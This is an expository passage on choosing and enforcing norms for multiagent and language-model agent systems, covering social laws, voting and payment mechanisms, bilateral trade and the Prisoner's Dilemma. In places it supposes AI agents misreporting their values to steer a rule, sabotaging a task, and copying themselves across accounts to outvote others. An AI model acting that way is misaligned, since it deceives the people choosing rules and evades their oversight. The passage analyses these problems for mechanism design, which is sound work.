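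Neither criterion is easy to apply mechanically. Deciding whether a designer can safely lift even one ban is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a useful law exists that treats every situation alike. However, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a fast algorithm for two agents whose plans already fit together. It goes through the plans step by step and bans only the actions that would stop the other agent from following its plan.

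Shi and Naumov (2025) look for the law with the fewest bans in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*. In their example, factories a, b and c must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Giving each factory its own day takes six bans, but three are enough: a is banned from dumping on day 1, b on day 2 and c on day 3.

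Shi and Naumov call a law useful if it rules out every bad outcome, which means that each bad outcome includes at least one banned action. Designing such a law is a standard problem about hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. Each action is a point, each bad outcome is a link joining the actions that produce it, and the law must include a point from every link. Finding the smallest useful law is NP-hard. Known algorithms quickly find one at most k times that size, where k is the number of agents, and if a well-known conjecture holds, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor. For the three factories, a fast algorithm might therefore return up to three times as many bans as necessary.

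A weaker kind of law, called *gap-free*, ensures only that somebody is responsible whenever the bad outcome occurs. Banning factory a from dumping on day 1 is enough to achieve this. If all three factories dump on day 1, factory a has broken the law. If they all dump on day 2 or day 3, factories b and c are responsible, because either could have dumped safely on day 1. The fish may still die, but the factories have more room to negotiate a schedule that suits them.

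### When goals conflict

The number of bans in a law doesn't show which factories they restrict. Another law with three bans stops factory a from dumping on days 1 and 2 and factory b on day 3. It protects the fish equally well, but a can dump on only one day, while c can dump on any of the three. The factories would rank the two laws differently. Shi and Naumov's model cannot represent this disagreement because it has no payoffs.

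Requiring a minimal law does not settle the choice either. The track law has a mirror image that swaps clockwise and anti-clockwise, which by symmetry is also useful and minimal. Suppose one company's robot mostly needs to go one station clockwise and another's mostly needs to go one station anti-clockwise. The original law guarantees that the first robot arrives in one step and the second in five, and the mirror image reverses these figures. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz acknowledge that choosing between minimal laws may need some outside criterion. When the agents' goals diverge, that criterion is itself in dispute.

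A designer can also bring in a standard of fairness without noticing. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) counts a law as useful if it lets each agent secure a payoff of at least t. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, B (4,1) and S (2,2) both pass if t is 1, but only S passes if t is 2. Raising t as far as possible therefore applies the egalitarian standard. Thresholds can differ between agents, and a designer who required 3 for the first agent and 1 for the second would get B.

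Sometimes no useful law exists. If two agents each need the same machine permanently, no set of bans can satisfy both. The designer then has to substitute weaker, compatible goals, such as getting the machine again and again, and in doing so already decides how much each agent gives up.

A fixed law may not achieve even these weaker goals. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes two consumers who repeatedly ask a producer for the same good, which it can supply only one unit at a time. A fixed rule can exclude the first consumer, exclude the second, or leave the producer free to choose. Under either of the first two rules, one consumer never gets the good, and the third allows the producer to serve the same consumer forever. A rule that keeps a queue or tracks whose turn it is eventually serves both. "The agents take turns", one of the candidate rules for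 Alice and Bob's repository, is a rule of this kind because it has to resolve the same clash differently on different occasions. Rules with memory are harder to find. Deciding whether a suitable one exists is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### What if agents can disobey?

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the rules, and they leave open how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. The assumption is reasonable when one company builds all the robots, but much less so when each agent's developer can consider whether obeying them serves the developer's interests.

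*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as a choice. In its example, two agents want a resource they cannot share, and whichever has it can keep it or hand it over. Each agent ranks situations from 0 to 8 by the strongest guarantee it has, up to permanent possession. Without a norm, both are at level 4, where getting the resource always remains possible but is never certain. A norm that requires the holder to hand it over raises both to level 6 if both comply, because each is then sure to get the resource again and again. If only one agent complies, the other rises to level 7, because it is sure to get the resource and can then keep it. The table shows how many levels each agent gains over having no norm.

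| | Second agent complies | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The norm is fair, and both agents prefer mutual compliance to having no norm. But mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner complies gains 3 by defecting and only 2 by complying. An agent whose partner defects gains nothing either way. A designer would want a norm under which universal compliance is an equilibrium, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Sanctions can change these payoffs, but they have to be added to the social law, which only lists forbidden actions.

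Tennenholtz shows that laws can be more stable than conventions that prescribe a single move for each agent. Suppose one of two robots wants to share a lane and the other wants separate lanes. Whichever lanes a convention prescribes, one robot would rather switch. A law that bans only a third, dangerous lane leaves each robot unsure which lane the other will use. If each robot judges its options by their worst possible result, neither has a reason to break this law. Stable laws exist in more situations than stable conventions, but not in all, and finding them is hard in general. The result depends on agents being this cautious. Tennenholtz thinks caution suits an agent whose owner has contracted to deliver specific results.

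Full compliance is not always necessary. *Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) describes a system in which every agent must work on one of two tasks. With 100 agents, the first task needs 80 to 90 and the second needs 20 to 60, so both succeed only if exactly 80 work on the first. Suppose 60 agents can coordinate and see what the rest are doing. If the other 40 all choose the second task, the first fails. A norm that binds just 20 of those 40 to the first task solves the problem, because the 60 can compensate for whatever the remaining 20 do. But this works only if the 60 want both tasks to succeed. Agents with divergent objectives might use the same flexibility to sabotage the task they care less about.

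A designer might also look for norms that agents would keep after trying the alternatives. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes agents that follow different sets of norms and earn rewards that depend on whom they meet. The aim is to find evolutionarily stable norms, meaning that once most agents follow them, agents with other norms do no better. The agents can adopt different norms, but the model still assumes that they obey the ones they have.

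### What the designer has to know

To write the rules in advance, a designer needs a list of the robots' possible destinations and a model of what the agents can do. The designer does not need to know where each robot is currently going, because a useful law accommodates every destination on the list. Traffic rules work for strangers for the same reason. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that computing a law in advance may be infeasible when the agents' makeup is unknown or changes over time.

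One response is to have a program write the norms while the system runs. *IRON*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, presents a program that does this for simulated traffic. It looks for norms that are effective, so that cars coordinate, and necessary, so that it does not over-regulate them. According to *Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario*, the program regulated traffic successfully even when some agents did not comply, and it can produce norms for an online community whose members share content. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues later aim for smaller sets of norms in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*. A smaller set is easier to reason about, but it can restrict agents more. For example, "Give way to any approaching car" replaces several specific rules but applies in more situations than any of them.

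A second response is to learn norms from records of past behaviour. This can help when agents cannot directly obey the system's objective. For example, drivers cannot fully control whether they collide, but if collisions follow high speeds in the records, the designer can ban high speeds. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, start from records labelled as good or bad and look for a norm that agents violated in every bad record and in none of the good ones. Finding such a norm is also NP-complete, and for some sets of records none exists. Finding the smallest adequate change to an existing norm, which people who already accept that norm might prefer, is equally hard.

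Both methods reduce what the designer must know about the agents' internal workings, but someone must still decide which outcomes are bad. This is easy in traffic because everybody wants to avoid a crash. In the repository, Alice might label a delayed security fix as a failure, while Bob labels it as a normal result of keeping the code orderly. Their labels would produce different norms from the same records.

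The designer can therefore ask the parties what they value. Each party's requirements might be expressed as values, such as privacy or patient safety, and the designer could choose the norms that promote those values best. Alternatively, the parties' agents could negotiate over a draft and propose revisions that promote their own values. Suppose a hospital's draft rule lets any doctor open any patient's record in an emergency. An agent that puts privacy first might propose limiting access to the doctors treating the patient, and one that puts safety first might accept this if a doctor can override the limit and explain why afterward. Talking about values can reveal such compromises, which bargaining over fixed rules would miss. But if privacy and safety still conflict after every clever revision, somebody has to weigh them, and the parties are back to a bargaining problem. (A designer could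 instead auction the choice of law, but the bids would be informative only if agents had no reason to misstate what each law is worth to them.)

Language models make the designer's job harder. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that programmers wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans of older software agents, whereas a language model's knowledge is a black box. A designer therefore has to infer a language-model agent's goals from its instructions and behaviour. Such agents also coordinate in natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous. If the rule is "security fixes go first", Bob's agent could argue that removing duplicated login code is a security fix.

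### Who writes the rules in practice

For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent of a social law is control over their tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, whoever runs the server for a shared repository can offer a tool that proposes edits and leave out one that overwrites other people's work. An agent that reaches the repository only through that server cannot overwrite that work, whatever its owner wants. Telling the agent not to overwrite work is weaker, because the agent may ignore or misread the instruction. The protocol doesn't specify which tools to offer or whose request goes first, so the people who run the servers decide both.

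Other protocols, such as Agent-to-Agent, leave similar questions open. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. These records help merchants check that a purchase is genuine and help settle later disputes. But if two agents are each authorised to buy the last seat on a flight, the records do not determine which should get it. Even MPAC, which is meant for agents with several principals, does not specify whose edit should prevail.

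Those decisions therefore fall mostly to the companies that own the platforms, which have interests of their own. Shoham and Tennenholtz's designer is outside the system and wants every agent to be able to reach its goals. But a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to prefer rules that get deals closed quickly, whichever side gets the better price.

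## Can agents be brought to reveal what they want?

Every standard for comparing norms requires the agents' payoffs, which a selector seldom has. Only an agent, or the principal behind it, knows what a norm is worth to that agent, so the selector has to ask. Because the answers determine the norm, an agent may gain by lying.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, tripling the second agent's payoffs moves the utilitarian choice from B (4,1) to S (2,2). The second agent can therefore get 2 instead of 1 merely by claiming that its payoffs are three times as large as they are. That lie doesn't move the Nash solution, but another one does. If the second agent claims that B is worth nothing to it, the largest product comes from S alone, and the agent gets 2 instead of the 1.5 that a fair coin would give it. (Agents can also lie about who broke a rule, which is a problem for enforcement.)

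A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent gains by misreporting what it wants. The strong version, often called strategy-proofness, requires honesty to be an agent's best policy whatever the others report. A weaker version requires honesty to be best only on average, given what the agent believes about the others and if they are honest too.

### The revelation principle

For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a mechanism in which the designer asks the agents for their private information, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. This result, the *revelation principle*, means that a designer cannot achieve more with sealed offers or many rounds of haggling than with a suitable mechanism that relies on asking the agents directly.

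*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sketches the proof. Suppose each agent confidentially reports to a program what the outcome is worth to it. The program then computes what an agent with that value would have done in the original procedure and does it on the agent's behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so the agents' original strategies could not have been in equilibrium.

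According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several researchers later extended it. The principle lets a designer search only among truthful mechanisms, then translate the best one into a more realistic procedure. It also means that if no truthful mechanism can achieve a goal, no other procedure can either. But the principle covers only the honest equilibrium, and the same mechanism may have other equilibria in which the agents lie.

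### When agents only rank the norms

The simplest thing to ask for is a ranking. Suppose a third engineer, Carol, also has an agent in Alice and Bob's repository, and a third candidate rule, F, lets whoever announces an edit first go first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent** | B | S | F |
| **Bob's agent** | S | F | B |
| **Carol's agent** | F | B | S |

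Two of the three agents prefer B to S, two prefer S to F, and two prefer F to B. A majority would therefore vote to replace whichever norm the group adopts.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine the rankings of a finite group of agents into a single group ranking, and he set four conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. If all the agents prefer one norm to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two norms must depend only on how the agents rank those two, which is Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. No agent can be a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always become the group's. With three or more norms, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

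The cycle helps explain why. Suppose a rule breaks it by ranking B first, S second and F third. The group then prefers B to F, although only Alice's agent does. By independence, the group must prefer B to F whenever Alice's agent does and the other two disagree, whatever anyone thinks of S. Arrow's proof shows that an agent with this power over one pair of norms must have it over every pair, which makes Alice's agent a dictator.

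The problem remains even if a selector needs only a winner, not a full ranking. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that picks one winner without using chance, if at least three norms can win and agents may have any ranking. For example, agents might vote between B and S, then between the winner and F. With honest votes, B beats S and then loses to F, which Alice's agent likes least. If Alice's agent instead votes for S in the first round, S wins that round and then beats F, so Alice's agent gets its second choice by lying.

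Picking an agent at random and giving it its favourite norm is truthful, but may impose a norm that everyone else ranks last.

The other escapes drop a different assumption. With only two norms, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only help the norm the agent likes less. But whoever chooses the two norms can influence the result. In the cycle, a person can ensure that S wins by putting only S and F to the vote.

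Another escape is available when the options lie on a line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each agent has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose three agents must agree on a limit for automatic requests to a job queue, and their favourite limits are 2, 5 and 20 a second. The selector can adopt the median, 5. The agent that wants 2 gains nothing by reporting 0, since the median stays at 5, and reporting more than 5 would raise the limit. Likewise, the agent that wants 20 can't raise the limit by misreporting, and would lower it by reporting less than 5. The three repository rules don't fit this pattern, because each rule in the cycle is some agent's last choice. If preferences were single-peaked, no agent would rank the middle rule last, whatever order the rules were placed in on the line.

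### Charging agents for their influence

Rankings also leave out how much each agent cares. If agents can attach money values to the norms, a selector can make exaggeration expensive. The economist Edward Clarke proposed a way to do this in 1971. The selector adopts the norm with the largest total reported value. Each agent then pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

payment = (the largest total the others could have had without this agent) − (the others' total under the norm adopted).

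The formula uses reported values, so the selector can compute it. In the running example, with payoffs in money, it gives these results.

| | Honest reports | Second agent triples its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total for B | 5 | 7 |
| Reported total for S | 4 | 8 |
| Norm adopted | B | S |
| First agent's payment | 1 | 0 |
| Second agent's payment | 0 | 2 |
| First agent ends with | 3 | 2 |
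| Second agent ends with | 1 | 0 |

If both agents report honestly, B wins. The first agent pays 1 because its presence leaves the second with B, worth 1 to it, instead of S, worth 2. The second pays nothing because the first would have chosen B anyway. If the second agent triples its reports, S wins, but the second must pay the 2 that the first loses from the change. Its net gain is then 0, compared with 1 if it had reported honestly.

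Lying fails in general for the same reason. After paying, the second agent has its own true value plus the first agent's reported value, minus 4, which is the most the first agent could have had alone. The second agent can't change the 4, so it can only try to make the sum of the two values as large as possible, and the selector already does that when the second agent reports honestly.

The payments have to go to someone outside the group who has no say in the choice. If the selector gave the first agent's payment to the second, the second could raise that payment by claiming that S is worth 2.9 to it. B would still win, by 5 to 4.9, but the first agent would now pay 1.9, and the second would end with 2.9. Sending the payments outside the group can leave the agents with a large loss. With honest reports, they keep 3 and 1, a total of 4, which is no more than S would have given them without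 payments.

Clarke's method also assumes that agents can put a monetary value on their goals. An agent instructed never to expose a patient's record may be unable to do so. Even when agents can, a large company can outbid a lone developer who has more at stake.

### What voluntary deals lose

Somebody also has to impose Clarke's payments. Suppose instead that S is already in force and B can replace it only if the second agent consents. The first agent would gain 2 from the change and the second would lose 1, so both would be better off if the first paid the second any amount between 1 and 2. But if neither knows the other's figure, the first has a reason to understate its gain and the second to overstate its loss, so they may fail to agree.

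Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that losses of this kind are unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns one object and there is one potential buyer. Each knows its own value for the object, but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Both parties care only about expected profit. Under these conditions, no mechanism can at once make honesty an equilibrium, ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part, run without outside money, and transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more. By the revelation principle, no form of haggling can meet the last three conditions in equilibrium either.

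In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more, the average gain would be 1/6. The best feasible mechanism transfers it only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This yields an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the maximum (Schottmüller, 2023, *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*).

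A simple game achieves this. The buyer and the seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. If the seller's value is 0.3, it asks for 0.45 and they trade. The agents don't name their true values in this game, but honesty would be an equilibrium if a program asked for their values and submitted these prices for them.

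An outside subsidy averaging 1/6 would make efficient trade possible. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays only what the object is worth to the seller, and a seller has no reason to overstate its value if it receives what the object is worth to the buyer. The subsidy covers the difference between these two amounts, which is the entire gain from trade.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown that mechanisms with the weaker kind of truthfulness can be efficient without a subsidy. But some participants may then expect to lose by taking part, so someone, such as a platform's owner, has to force them to.

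The theorem has other limits. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 always produces the right trades. Schottmüller also cites work showing that the problem disappears when the two parties start as co-owners with sufficiently equal shares, and that it becomes small in large markets.

Schottmüller's remedy is to give each party less precise information about its own value. Suppose the buyer learns only whether its value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether its value is below 2/3. If both answers are yes, they trade at 1/2. The average gain is then 4/27, about 89% of the maximum, and finer categories raise this to 97.5%. Principals might use this method more easily with AI agents than with human negotiators, because they decide what to put in an agent's instructions. But it works only if each side believes that the other's agent, and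 whoever instructs it, lacks the finer information.

### Buying restrictions from the agents

The selector can also pay the agents. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) apply this to social laws, which forbid certain actions in advance. They assume that only the agent knows how much each ban costs it, so the designer buys restrictions through an auction.

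Each agent bids a single number, its cost per forbidden action. The designer assigns values to properties that a law might give the system, such as "the system never enters an error state", and knows how probable different costs are. The designer then chooses the law with the highest value after subtracting an adjusted cost for every ban. The adjustment raises each bid because agents with low costs must be paid more than their costs to report them honestly. For each ban, the agent is paid the highest amount it could have bid and still had the action banned.

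Suppose one ban is worth 30 to the designer and the agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The adjustment then doubles the bid, so the designer buys the ban if the bid is at most 15, and pays 15 whenever it buys. An agent whose cost is 10 cannot raise its payment by bidding 14, and if it bids 16 it loses a profitable sale. But if the agent's cost is 18, the designer does not buy the ban, even though it is worth 12 more to the designer than it costs the agent, because the mechanism maximises the designer's expected profit rather than the total benefit to everyone.

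Wu and colleagues also give an example with two agents that share a storage device and cause an error if both write to it at once. Each ban on the first agent costs it 10, and each ban on the second costs it 15. With no bans, the system is worth 32 to the designer. Banning each agent from writing while the other controls the device raises that value to 90 and costs 25, which leaves 65. A law with two further bans has a value of 106 but costs 50, which leaves 56. This comparison assumes that the designer already knows the costs. A designer that has to rely on bids uses the adjusted costs instead.

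Wu and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best for each agent whatever the others bid, that no honest agent loses by taking part, and that no other mechanism with the weaker kind of truthfulness and voluntary participation gives the designer a higher expected profit. But the best law is hard to compute. The number of possible laws doubles with each action that a law might forbid. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the same growth with a salad bar, where 30 ingredients allow more than a billion salads. Finding the best law is *FP^NP-complete*, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly if it had instant answers to NP-complete ones. Wu and colleagues therefore translate the problem into an integer linear program, a standard format for which mature commercial software exists. This software can often handle large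 cases, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time. Stopping at a fairly good law is also risky, because an agent might then gain by misreporting to steer the search.

Assuming that every ban has the same cost is crude. A ban on overwriting a colleague's files may hinder a coding agent far more than a ban on editing comments. Wu and colleagues also describe their method as self-enforcing, which seems too generous. Their condition ensures that an agent prefers accepting the law and the money to staying out, but not that it prefers obeying the law to taking the money and breaking it.

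### Agents that can copy themselves

All these results assume that the selector knows how many agents there are. An AI agent may be able to open new accounts and run a copy of itself in each. In the queue example, the agent that wants a limit of 20 could add two copies of itself. The five reports would be 2, 5, 20, 20 and 20, and the median would rise from 5 to 20.

Clarke's payments fail too. Suppose the second agent in the running example enters one copy of itself, and both claim to value S at 3 and B at 0. S wins by 8 to 4. If either were absent, S would still win by 5 to 4, so neither changes the outcome and the agent gets S without paying.

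Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study voting rules that meet two conditions. They call a rule *false-name-proof* if no voter gains by casting the same ballot several times. A stronger version also covers extra ballots that differ from the first. The second condition, *participation*, requires that no voter does better by not voting.

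Together, the two conditions are very restrictive. Suppose that someone adds a copy of Bob's ballot. Bob cannot prefer the new result, because the rule is false-name-proof. A real voter with Bob's preferences who cast that second ballot could not prefer the old result, because the rule satisfies participation. If nobody is indifferent between norms, the result must be the same, so a thousand identical ballots count for no more than one. This protects the group from copies, but it also means that a thousand real voters with the same preferences cannot outvote one.

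Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no such rule can treat all options alike unless it uses chance. With two norms, B and S, one ballot might rank B first and another S. Swapping the norms' names then gives the same pair of ballots, so the winner should not change. But if the rule treats the norms alike, swapping their names should also swap the winner. The rule therefore has to favour one norm from the start, perhaps the one already in force.

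Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that choosing at random adds little. The rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, satisfy participation and meet the stronger version of false-name-proofness all work in nearly the same way. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, or flips a coin if they disagree. In the three-agent cycle, each norm wins a third of the time. If the rule draws B and S, it flips a coin even when 999 voters prefer B and only one prefers S.

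As with ordinary voting, better rules are possible when agents' preferences are more limited. For the queue, the selector could adopt the lowest limit that any agent names, though this lets the strictest agent decide. No agent gains by adding copies of itself, because copies can't raise the limit and the agent that wants the lowest one already gets it. Agents might also vote on a list of separate bans, where their view of each ban doesn't depend on the others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a result that only two rules are then truthful and false-name-proof, treat all the bans alike, and leave every combination possible. One adopts every ban that gets at least one vote, and the other adopts only bans that every agent votes for.

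A more practical defence may be to verify identities and give each principal one vote, however many agents it runs. Some blockchain systems instead make voting costly, which deters copies but favours voters who can easily afford it.

### Do language-model agents report honestly?

Under a truthful mechanism, an agent does best by reporting honestly, but it still has to recognise this. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested language models in three-bidder auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is Clarke's payment for a single object, because the winner's presence deprives the others of exactly what the object was worth to the runner-up. Each bidder should therefore bid its true value, which lay between $0 and $49 in the experiments.

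Four older models bid too little. The average shortfall ranged from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o explained one of its bids as an attempt to "maximize my profit if I win", which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. It used much the same strategy whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

In a second version of the auction, where the price rose step by step and each model only had to decide whether to stay in, Gemma's average shortfall dropped from $5.30 to $0.30. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, while asking them to think about their opponents increased it. Designers may therefore get more honest reports by simplifying the decision than by asking for more reasoning.

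More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost exact, with an average error of $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many cases it had correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar contrast between two smaller models under the same truthful mechanism. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in 30 of 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. The outcome was efficient every time, so an efficient outcome is poor evidence that agents reported their values honestly.

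Models also do well in some mechanisms without payments. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings on behalf of job seekers, students and parents. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply to places in the order of their lists, and each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Honest ranking is the best strategy for applicants. In two test markets, the models ranked honestly 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under the Boston mechanism, where applicants can gain by lying, the models often lied and often got better places as a result.

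But strategy-proof mechanisms did not always produce honest reports. Under top trading cycles, a more complicated one, Gemini's honesty was mostly between 70% and 90%. Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy even though the prompt mentioned neither. Perhaps the models partly recall textbook answers, which would help explain why an unfamiliar description misled Claude Sonnet 5. If so, a new mechanism for choosing norms may get less honest reports than a well-known one.

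*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the more radical objection that payments like Clarke's cannot work for language-model agents at all, because their preferences change with the prompt. That seems too strong. If the prompt stays the same while an agent reports and pays, the agent has one set of values for that period, and the usual proof applies. But those values may not be the principal's. A slightly different instruction could lead Bob's agent to honestly report a different value for S.

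Without payments, models may even reveal more than is in their interest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) had eight models advise someone about a number, such as an estimate, when the adviser wanted that person to settle on a higher one. In theory, such an adviser should be vague and mention only a range. By default, the models instead stated the true number plus their own bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, but a selector that doesn't know how far Bob's agent leans towards S cannot make that correction.

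## What makes a self-interested agent keep to a rule?

An agent can help choose a rule, report honestly what the rule is worth to it, and then break the rule. The standard model of the temptation to do so is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a social dilemma in which each of two agents either cooperates by keeping to the rule or defects by breaking it.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
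|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 2. As in the job queue, two self-interested agents both defect, and here they end up with 1 each instead of 2.

Promises don't change this. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room if the car were sure to keep moving, but once the car is in that driver's lane, it may prefer to stay there. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention two other arrangements that fail. One agent can commit to its move before the other chooses, but if it commits to cooperating, the other gets 3 by defecting. A third party can recommend moves to both agents, but an agent still gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate. The devices that work change either how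 others treat a defecting agent or what it is paid.

### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two agents play another. Both follow a strategy called *grim trigger*: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. An agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. The expected number of later rounds is

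δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings no net gain if the expected number of further rounds is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is 0.8, for example, the agents can expect four more rounds, so a defector gains 1 and loses 4. The threat is also credible, because an agent whose partner will always defect does best by defecting too. An equilibrium is called *subgame perfect* if it remains an equilibrium after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

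A milder strategy, *tit-for-tat*, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An agent that defects once against it and then cooperates again gains 1 in the first round but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next. The expected loss is 2δ, so the threshold is again 1/2. Tit-for-tat also lets an agent repair an accidental defection by accepting one bad round, whereas under grim trigger a single accident ends cooperation permanently.

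Self-interested agents will keep to a rule only if they don't know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither agent has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing that happens in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Constant defection is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed (*Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, 2018).

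Language models don't fully follow this argument. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with one designed to exploit them. In the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated, while Gemini's choice depended on what it had been told about the partner. Anyone who knows that an agent runs on Claude could therefore defect in the last round and expect the agent to cooperate. Because the partners were scripted, the experiment doesn't show how long two such models would cooperate with each other.

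### Reputation among strangers

Agents on a large platform may never meet the same partner twice, but a defector can still suffer later if its next partners can see its record. *First-order* information is what an agent did in its past encounters. *Higher-order* information also includes who its partners were and what they had done before.

The difference matters because punishment can look like cheating. Suppose agent A defects against an innocent partner, B, and agent C later meets A and defects in response. If agent D then meets C and has only first-order information, it sees that C defected but not why, and may punish C. Agents that expect this will hesitate to punish anyone, which makes cheating safer.

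A strategy called *standing* solves the problem. Every agent starts with the label "good" and loses it only by defecting against a good partner. Good agents cooperate with each other and defect against bad ones. C stays good after defecting against A, because A was already bad. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round, as under grim trigger, so the threshold is still 1/2. But D can work out the labels only if it can trace the histories of C's partners, their partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can still be an equilibrium with only first-order information, but their proof relies on threats that agents may not want to carry out.

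Even a vague reputation affects how often language models cooperate. In the 20-round games, the three models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with partners described as competitive.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A *mediator* is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan it announces in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does.

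| First agent's choice | Second agent delegates | Second agent cooperates alone | Second agent defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperates alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defects alone** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The table shows the first agent's payoffs. Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the other agent delegates too. The agents don't need to expect to interact again or have a record of each other's behaviour, but they do need a mediator that both trust to follow its plan. A navigation app plays a similar role when it coordinates its users' routes.

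The second half of the plan is essential because if the mediator cooperated for a lone delegator, the other agent could stay out, defect and get 3. In a market, a mediator might instead cancel any trade that only one party has delegated. According to the instructions given to agents in the marketplace simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), this prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using the mediator.

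### Paying for cooperation

A *contract* changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the agents sign an agreement that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount t. A defector with a cooperative partner then gets 3 − t, which is less than 2 if t is above 1. A cooperator whose partner defects gets t, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting, again if t is above 1. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. With t = 1.5, the payoffs are:

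| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

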